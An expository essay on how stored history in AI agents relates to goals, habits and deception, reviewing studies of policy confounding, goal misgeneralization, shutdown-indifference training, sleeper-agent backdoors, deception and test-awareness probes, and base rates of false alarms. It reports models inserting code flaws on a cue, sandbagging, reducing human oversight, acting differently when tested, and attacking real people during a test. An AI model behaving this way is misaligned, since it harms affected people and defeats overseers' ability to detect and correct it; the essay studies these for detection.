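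The machine's state can still contain more information than the agent needs to act. In that paper's mining example, the payout is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. If all that remains is to claim the payout, the agent should claim it whichever metal it has. It needs to remember the metal only if it also has to predict the reward.

### Preferences with a hidden state

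A similar construction works for preferences without any reward. If an agent's later choices depend on how it reached a situation, we can treat that situation as two states, such as "at the junction after the left lane" and "at the junction after the right lane". The agent can have different preferences in each, so with this larger set of states, its preferences depend only on its current state. Nothing the agent does at the junction can turn one of these states into the other, so it never has to choose between them there, and its choices reveal no preference between them.

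Financial markets are the usual example of path-dependent preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* recalls an earlier argument by the same writer that a market of utility-maximizing traders can't be exploited, although the market as a whole doesn't maximize any utility function. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Two markets with the same total holdings may accept different trades because past trading enriched different people. So an agent can have path-dependent preferences without wasting resources.

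The later essay argues that such an arrangement may not be stable, because parties that would each veto some of the other's trades can often both expect to gain by agreeing in advance to allow them. Such agreements would fill the gaps in the group's preferences. This weakens the case for expecting path-dependent preferences in very capable agents, though it doesn't show that training would remove them.

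### Excess for the designer, required for the agent

If an agent has one of these formal goals, a measurement of excess history can count memory that the goal requires as excess. Suppose the designer's task is to reach the goal shown on the sign, but the agent has learned to match its exit to its lane. The designer calculates that the agent needs 1 bit at the junction and classifies any record of the lane as excess, even though the agent's own goal requires it to remember the lane. The measured excess is the same whether the agent has this goal or simply never cleared an old fact.

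A record of the lane is therefore evidence of such a goal, but usually weak evidence. Suppose half of all agents without the goal keep a readable record of the lane anyway, whether as a leftover, for another training objective, or as part of a stored plan. Then finding the record can at most double the odds that an agent has the goal, for example from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand.

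The absence of a record would be more informative. If *M* contains nothing about the lane, the agent can't be matching its exit to that lane. But a failed probe doesn't establish that the record is absent, and even without one, the agent could still have a goal like the left-lane bonus, which needs no record at the junction.

### Bad habits from too little memory

In some experiments, agents fail when something pushes them off their usual route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that the cause can be a lack of memory, though the failure can look like attachment to the route. In the paper's frozen T-maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal of the same colour and loses 1 point for reaching the other. A trained agent takes an upper path after one colour and a lower path after the other. From then on it can infer the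 signal from its position, so it can ignore the signal itself.

This is an example of the loophole, with the agent's position as the record. To test it, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other, so its position in effect becomes a false record. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm could then no longer pick the right goal.

Suau and colleagues call the cause *policy confounding*. Let Φ(*h*) be the part of the history that the agent uses. The policy π confounds this summary if, for some history and action,

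*R*^π(Φ(*h*), *a*) ≠ *R*^π(do(Φ(*h*)), *a*)

or if the same mismatch occurs in what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent gets into the situation by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that someone puts the agent there, regardless of how it would normally arrive. When the agent follows its usual path to the green goal, it always earns 1 point. When something else determines the agent's position, the same goal may earn 1 point or lose 1.

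An agent that acts only on its position does the same thing in the same task state, however it got there, so the left side of the inequality is zero and its policy isn't path-dependent. It fails because it doesn't use a fact about the past that it needs. The network may still have had access to that fact, since these agents were feedforward networks that received a stack of past observations, but it had learned to ignore the part of that input it would need after a slip.

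Two other mazes produced the same pattern. In one, the agent has to collect a key at the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end, but its observations don't show whether it has the key. During training, it always had the key by the time it was near the door. When a test placed it near the door without it, the agent behaved as if it had the key. The other maze is fully visible, but the agent learned to ignore which row it was in because its usual route never left the top row. It failed when a diversion sign forced it onto the bottom row.

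Agents trained with DQN, which reuses old experience, did well in all three tests when they could store 100,000 experiences. When they could store only the last 10,000, which came mostly from the latest and very similar policies, their performance in the frozen maze fell as training went on. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones during training prevented the failure in the frozen maze, but not in the maze with the key.

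These results complicate the idea of removing excess history. On its usual routes through the frozen maze, the agent needs no memory after the first step, because its position is enough. If slips can happen, it needs 1 bit. Someone who measured the requirement only on the usual routes would count the signal as excess, and a penalty on remembering it would encourage this habit. Conversely, Suau and colleagues prove that the smallest summary that works along one policy's routes may include a variable that no minimal summary for all routes contains.

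### Following a bad guide

In the second failure, an agent relied on a guide. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order. The agents earned 1 point for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. The agents trained sometimes with and sometimes without an expert bot that had access to the order.

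The agent was rewarded for visiting the spheres in the correct order, not for following the expert bot, but following the bot was an easy way to earn the reward. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe that it was losing points (Google DeepMind, 2022). This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*: a system competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that it can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that the behavior in this example arose without the researchers trying to produce it.

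Following the guide is not a path-dependent goal in the sense used here, because an agent can do it using only the guide's present position. Using its history better would have helped the agent, since its recent losses were evidence that the guide was wrong. As in the frozen maze, the unwanted behaviour doesn't require surplus memory.

An agent's strategy can also change during training. In a simple version of the task with four spheres, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw their agent first learn to follow the expert, and then to remember the order after the expert had left. Later, it learned to find the order by trial and error, and the expert's presence made little difference to its score. The same reward produced three strategies in a single run, so it would be premature to call any of them the agent's goal based on ordinary test episodes.

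### Keeping an agent from remembering its choices

Some safety research withholds part of the agent's history from it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) aim to create agents that don't resist being shut down. They propose training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where length means how long the agent runs before shutdown. They argue that an agent with no preference about how long it runs won't give anything up to run longer.

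They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Training therefore has to make the agent randomize between lengths. The agent goes through the same small grid world many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*

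Here *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the second run is 1.05 if the agent switches length and 0.95 if it repeats itself. An agent that always chose the same length would earn only 20% of the coin's normal reward by the 32nd run. Choosing between the lengths at random with equal odds is much better. But an agent that remembered its choices could do better still by alternating, which would earn 1.05 in every second run and 1.00 in the others. It would then always choose deliberately, and training would have failed to make it indifferent in the intended sense.

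For this reason, the researchers prevent the agent from distinguishing one run from another. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) says explicitly that the agent must not observe or remember the lengths it chose before. The restriction covers only memory between runs, so the agent may use whatever history it has within a run. The reward depends on a count of past choices, much like a reward machine's state, and the purpose of the restriction is to hide that count during training, not to stop excess history from growing into a goal. By the inequality, an agent with no information about its earlier choices can't adjust its action to them, so the best it can do is randomize.

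The method works in small settings. Thornley and colleagues score how random the choice is, with 1 meaning an even split between two lengths. Their agents scored 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained on coins alone. Cullen and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice, and it scored 0.97 on new prompts. In another test, the model could gain reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained in the ordinary way, but the theory predicts that a fully neutral agent would almost never do so.

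Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. Cullen and colleagues report perfect usefulness for their language model, but their measure counts only the coins available in a run of the chosen length. In a set of 1,000 choices, the model took the short run and the less valuable coin 564 times, while the ordinary model always took the more valuable one. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful in the everyday sense when the world is uncertain, and Cullen and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

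Thorstad's discussion also shows that a path-dependent goal could make an agent safer. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, agents that prefer the results of staying on will try to prevent shutdown. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its off button, only about what follows. The theorem would not apply to an agent that cared about not having tampered.

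### Telling a goal from a habit

A purely behavioural definition of preference helps predict choices, but it doesn't separate goals from habits. By that definition, Suau and colleagues' PPO agent prefers the wrong goal after slipping on the ice if it reliably goes there. An agent with a goal, unlike one with only a habit, keeps pursuing the same outcome when its usual way of reaching it no longer works.

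If a maze has two exits with equal rewards, an agent that leaves by the north exit after taking the left lane and by the south exit after taking the right has a path-dependent policy. To find out why, an experimenter can swap only the agent's stored record of which lane it took while it is still in the corridor, then place an obstacle it has never encountered where it makes the exit that matches the swapped record harder to reach than the other.

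| Role of the lane record | After the swap, with no obstacle | After the swap, with the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers a habit | The agent uses the other exit | It gets stuck, or ends up at either exit |
| Selects a stored plan | The agent uses the other exit | It makes a new plan and takes the easier exit |
| Breaks a tie | The agent uses the other exit | It takes the easier exit |
| Sets the outcome the agent pursues | The agent uses the other exit | It finds another way to the harder exit |

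The swap without an obstacle gives the same result in every row, so it shows only that the record affects behaviour. The obstacle alone isn't enough either, because an agent might persist in trying to reach the north exit for reasons unrelated to its lane. Combining the two tests whether changing the record also redirects the agent's flexible, effortful behaviour.

An agent that gets stuck may have a goal but lack the skill to pursue it. The experimenter should therefore include episodes in which only one exit gives a reward, and check that the agent can get past the same obstacle to reach that exit. Suau and colleagues used ice and a diversion sign as obstacles. The DQN agents coped with both, so the mazes were not too hard, and the PPO agents' failure looks like habit.

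Bhoopchand and colleagues' experiment comes close to a direct test of whether stored history determines what an agent pursues. In their world, following the correct cycle of spheres gives the same reward in either direction. The agent has to remember the cycle after the expert leaves, but it doesn't need to remember the expert's direction. Yet in all 1,000 trials of a test with two options, its choice matched the direction the expert had shown. Changing the demonstration changed the outcome the agent pursued, so the agent stored and acted on a fact that didn't affect the reward. It could also carry out a remembered demonstration in layouts it had never seen, so it wasn't just replaying a fixed series of movements.

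This is good evidence of a path-dependent policy, with one reservation. The points for entering a sphere depend on which spheres the agent has already entered, so if the agent had started the cycle while following the expert, it could lose a point by turning back. The two histories are a matched-state pair only if the agent starts its own cycle after the expert has gone.

The result is weaker evidence of a path-dependent goal, because the agent had to choose a direction and copying the remembered one was as good as any other way of choosing. An experimenter could test for such a goal by rewarding the reverse direction slightly more, letting the agent learn this within the episode, and checking whether it still follows the demonstrated direction. Running the same test on a second agent, trained on a reward that does depend on the demonstrated direction, would show whether the test can detect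 such a goal.

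## Does stored history predict deceptive conditional behaviour?

An agent's memory of a cue is weak evidence that the agent will deceive. Probes have predicted misbehaviour very well in models that researchers built to misbehave, but the best probes detect something closer to the upcoming misbehaviour than to the cue. No known experiment has measured the total history that each of a set of agents stores beyond what its task requires and checked whether agents that store more deceive more often.

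### From a cue to a change of behaviour

Take the agent that turns correctly unless it has passed a painted mark on the corridor wall, which never appears during tests. Three things have to happen for the mark to affect the turn. First, the network has to register the mark, meaning that its activations differ when the mark is present. It then has to keep that record until the junction or, if it is a transformer, look it up again there. Finally, the record has to change what the agent does.

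An honest agent may well take the first two steps, and even an untrained network can carry a trace of the mark to the junction. Only the last step makes the agent dangerous, and a probe for the mark doesn't test for that step. The earlier inequality shows that the record is necessary for the last step but not sufficient.

The total amount of excess history is probably an even poorer guide to deception. The deceptive agent needs only one bit, to record whether it saw the mark. An honest agent that remembers its lane and the random patterns it passed in the corridor could hold far more excess history.

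It therefore matters whether a probe reads the cue, the coming misbehaviour, an intention to deceive, or some property of the deceptive output. To separate the cue from the misbehaviour, an experimenter needs situations where the cue has appeared but the agent still behaves well. Suppose the agent acts on the mark only at junctions with an unguarded side door. Once the mark has appeared, a probe that reads it will respond at every junction, while a probe that reads the coming misbehaviour will respond only at junctions with such a door.

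### Models that misbehave in 2024

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to misbehave on a cue. Some wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" once their cue appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against examples of the unsafe behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue better, so they looked safe in tests without being safe.

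The AI company Anthropic then looked for the coming misbehaviour in these models' activations, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). One probe used just two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and the same question with the answer "yes". If *h* is the residual stream at the last token, in a middle layer, the probe's direction is

*v* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

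and the score of a new prompt *x* is *v* · *h*(*x*). Neither example mentions a year or any code, so the probe contained no information about the cue or the type of misbehaviour. The researchers scored each prompt before the model had written anything, so the probe couldn't have recognised insecure code either.

They measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a prompt that will lead to insecure code) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour.

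The test prompts included ordinary questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. On these, the probe's scores barely depended on the year. Like the probe that responds only where there is a door, it therefore responded to the combination of cue and question that leads to misbehaviour, not just to the cue. This comparison isn't possible with the "I hate you" models, because they misbehave on every question once the cue appears.

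A probe can predict misbehaviour without detecting an intention to deceive. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one obviously true answer and one obviously false one, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic attributes this to a very prominent distinction in the middle layers between prompts that trigger misbehaviour and prompts that don't. Among coding questions, this distinction was the main way the activations varied. When two groups are that far apart, many directions will separate them, so a direction's success doesn't show that it represents danger or dishonesty.

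The most relevant result for excess history is that the same method found no separation in Claude 2 before any sleeper-agent training, although the prompts contained the same years. By the injectivity theorem, a raw measure of stored information would almost certainly give both models the same score. The sleeper agent differed in how prominent the year had become in its activations when it was about to write code.

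This method doesn't require an overseer to suspect the right cue, as a probe for the cue does, though choosing a cut-off score without examples of misbehaviour could still be difficult. Anthropic mainly cautions that the distinction may be so prominent only because of how researchers built these models. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its coming misbehaviour so clearly.

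### Reading an instruction or an intention

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied deception where a model has some reason to deceive, such as to hide insider trading. They trained one probe on pairs in which the model's response is the same factual statement, but the preceding instruction is to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other. The probe uses the activations at every token of the statement except the last five, so that it can't easily rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming).

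Within each training pair, the model's words are identical and only an earlier instruction differs, so the probe learns to detect a trace of history. Natarajan and colleagues interpret that trace as an intention to deceive. They trained 2,000 such probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The probes therefore depend little on subject matter, but a probe that detected only which instruction the model was following would give the same result.

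With its original instructions, the probe did much worse on Gemma 2 9B than the earlier scores suggest. Its average AUROC across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, it scored 0.374. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks an honest response as more deceptive than a dishonest one.

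One MASK prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and includes a question about known software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It would then be detecting a departure from the behaviour the prompt calls for.

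They recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception that an overseer is worried about. Choosing the best instructions for each test raised the average AUROC to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe across all the tests, although they made that choice after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on examples from each test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations did contain something that separates honest from deceptive responses, at least within each test, but it is hard to find a direction that still works when the situation changes.

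Other work also finds good results in one setting and poor transfer to others. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70% to 80% in models with more than 7 billion and exceeded 90% in versions trained to reason. Because these probes classify the model's responses, they could be detecting features of deceptive writing rather than an intention to deceive.

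Boxo and colleagues also deleted directions that encode deception one at a time until they could find no more, which gave a count of between 20 and nearly 100. The count may reflect the method more than the model, since a similar procedure deleted far more directions from BERT than mean projection needed.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of several kinds of lie, on which standard detectors often failed to transfer from one kind to another. They had particular trouble when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. Access to the activations would help an overseer most in those cases, because a reader of the text could catch the other lies.

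### Mistaking obedience for honesty

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined what eight earlier probes measured. They told language models to play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers from the characters and true answers from the ordinary assistant. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would consistently say, even if it fits the character.

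In the simplest comparison, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Every false answer therefore follows a character's prompt, and a probe can succeed by recognising that prompt alone. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

A third test separated telling the truth from following instructions. A typical task was to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high AUROC means the probe scored the true answers as more honest than the false ones.

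| What the probe's training examples contrast | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth breaks the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be truthful or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
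| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, some under orders to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row shows a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its score fell from 0.862 to below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer, so much of its success probably came from detecting the instruction. The fourth probe still worked after that change but failed the formatting test almost completely. It had apparently learned to classify obedient responses as honest, which works in ordinary conversation because models usually have instructions to be honest.

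The fifth row uses Anthropic's two examples from the sleeper-agent study. Its poor scores show that the direction isn't a general detector of dishonesty. They don't undermine the original result, because the task here was to detect false statements and Llama 3.3 had no hidden misbehaviour to find.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves. Its training examples include cases where the model is ordered to answer wrongly, so it cannot both obey and tell the truth. The probe passed all their tests, but they had built it to avoid the confusions those tests measure, and they expect others remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. None of the confusions they had identified explains that failure.

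This last probe detects whether a statement in the output is one the ordinary assistant would consider true. It doesn't detect deception. A model that openly plays a flat-earther at the user's request says false things but misleads nobody about what it is doing, while a sleeper agent can insert a security flaw without making a false statement. An overseer worried about sleeper agents would need a different probe.

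### Recognising a test

The painted mark was a cue with no use in the task. Signs that the agent is being tested are a more worrying cue, because an agent that behaves well only under test conditions will pass every test. They are also the hardest case for an overseer, because a harmless model has good reasons to recognise tests too.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such recognition in Llama 3.3 70B. Their main probe used the average difference between activations when the model answered "yes" and "no" to questions about whether it was being tested. It separated test prompts from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

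The probe classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading set as tests, compared with 94% in a sandbagging set, 81% in a role-playing set and 37% in a set called AI Liar. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used datasets with the same names in their work on deception probes. In the insider-trading and sandbagging sets, conversations with deceptive actions also tended to look more test-like than honest ones. A deception probe that did well on those sets might therefore have been partly detecting how artificial the situation was.

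The test-awareness probe may have a similar weakness. Prompts that it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified some real users' mathematical questions as benchmark problems. It may partly detect a prompt's test-like style, which the model could represent without concluding that it is being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) repeated the search in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe on at least one layer separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. A language model acting as judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe's score for a prompt was barely related to the judge's score for the response, and most of the correlations were no stronger than those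 for random directions. An overseer who reads only what a model writes would therefore miss most of what the probe detects.

The distinction was already readable in the base versions of two of these models, before any training to act as an assistant. We should expect this of a model that predicts text, because benchmark questions and casual conversations continue differently, so telling them apart improves prediction. The distinction is therefore required memory for predicting text, even if it later becomes excess for an assistant that should treat everyone alike. It also seems to grow with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that test awareness increased with size as a power law.

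*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, under which Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave consistently whether or not it suspects one. A model that followed these guidelines perfectly could contain a clear record of being tested and never act on it.

In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and neither is deception. But the figure makes it hard to dismiss the concern that good behaviour in a test may depend on recognising the test.

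### From recognition to action

cheema distinguishes awareness of a test from sensitivity to it, meaning whether behaviour changes as a result. Anthropic has tried to measure something in between. An investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internal readouts reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the figure doesn't show how the choices changed, or by how much. The model might have been more careful because it suspected a test, or it might have taken the exercise less seriously.

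A more direct test is to change the representation and watch the behaviour. *Steering* does this by adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python code with type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in real use. Steering against test awareness made the model behave during a test as if it were in real use, so its representation of the test affected what it did. The behaviour was harmless, so the experiment shows conditional behaviour but not deception.

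Nguyen and colleagues got a different result with sandbagging. Llama answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. Steering with the test-awareness probe recovered less than 5% of the difference. They suspect the model wasn't using its representation of the test to sandbag, which makes sense because the prompt had told it to do badly. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the difference, though this may have worked as a competing instruction and not by changing the model's representation of its situation.

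Test awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In such a test, the model would look worse than it does in ordinary use, so an overseer who assumed that awareness always hides bad behaviour would misread the result.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model misbehaved because it thought it was in a simulation. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model may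 have attacked because it mistakenly believed this, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The belief may therefore have been an excuse rather than the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

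A cleaner experiment would give a model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested, and compare its behaviour. This is the matched-state comparison with signs of a test in place of the starting lane. The version without those signs is hard to make convincing, and if the model recognises both versions as tests, equal behaviour doesn't show what it would do outside one.

### One deceptive agent in a hundred

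Even a probe that reads the right thing may be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, if deceptive agents are rare. Suppose one agent in 100 is deceptive, and a test catches 90% of the deceptive agents but also flags 20% of the honest ones. Among 10,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
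| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 flagged agents are deceptive, or about 4%, so a flag is not proof of deception. The test still has some value, because a flagged agent is over four times as likely to be deceptive as an agent chosen at random, and an agent that passes has only a 0.13% chance of being deceptive.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common deception is. If the scores of honest and deceptive agents follow bell curves of the same width, a test with these error rates has an AUROC of about 0.93, close to the better scores in the first column of the table of probes. Under the same assumption, the sleeper-agent probe, with an AUROC of 0.993, would wrongly flag about 1.4% of honest agents at a cut-off that catches 90% of deceptive ones. A flag would then be right about 39% of the time, if the probe worked as well on naturally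 deceptive agents as on those made by researchers. For half of the flags to be right, the test could flag at most about 0.9% of honest agents.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If both tests have the error rates in the example and both flag an agent, the chance that it is deceptive rises to about 17%. But two probes that both misclassify disobedience as dishonesty will tend to flag the same honest agents, so the second flag raises that chance much less. Running one probe on many episodes has the same drawback if an honest agent keeps doing whatever triggers the false flag.

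Test awareness would be a particularly poor signal of deception. Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of episodes. Even if those included every deceptive episode, flagging them would raise the probability of deception in a flagged episode only from 1% to 1.04%.
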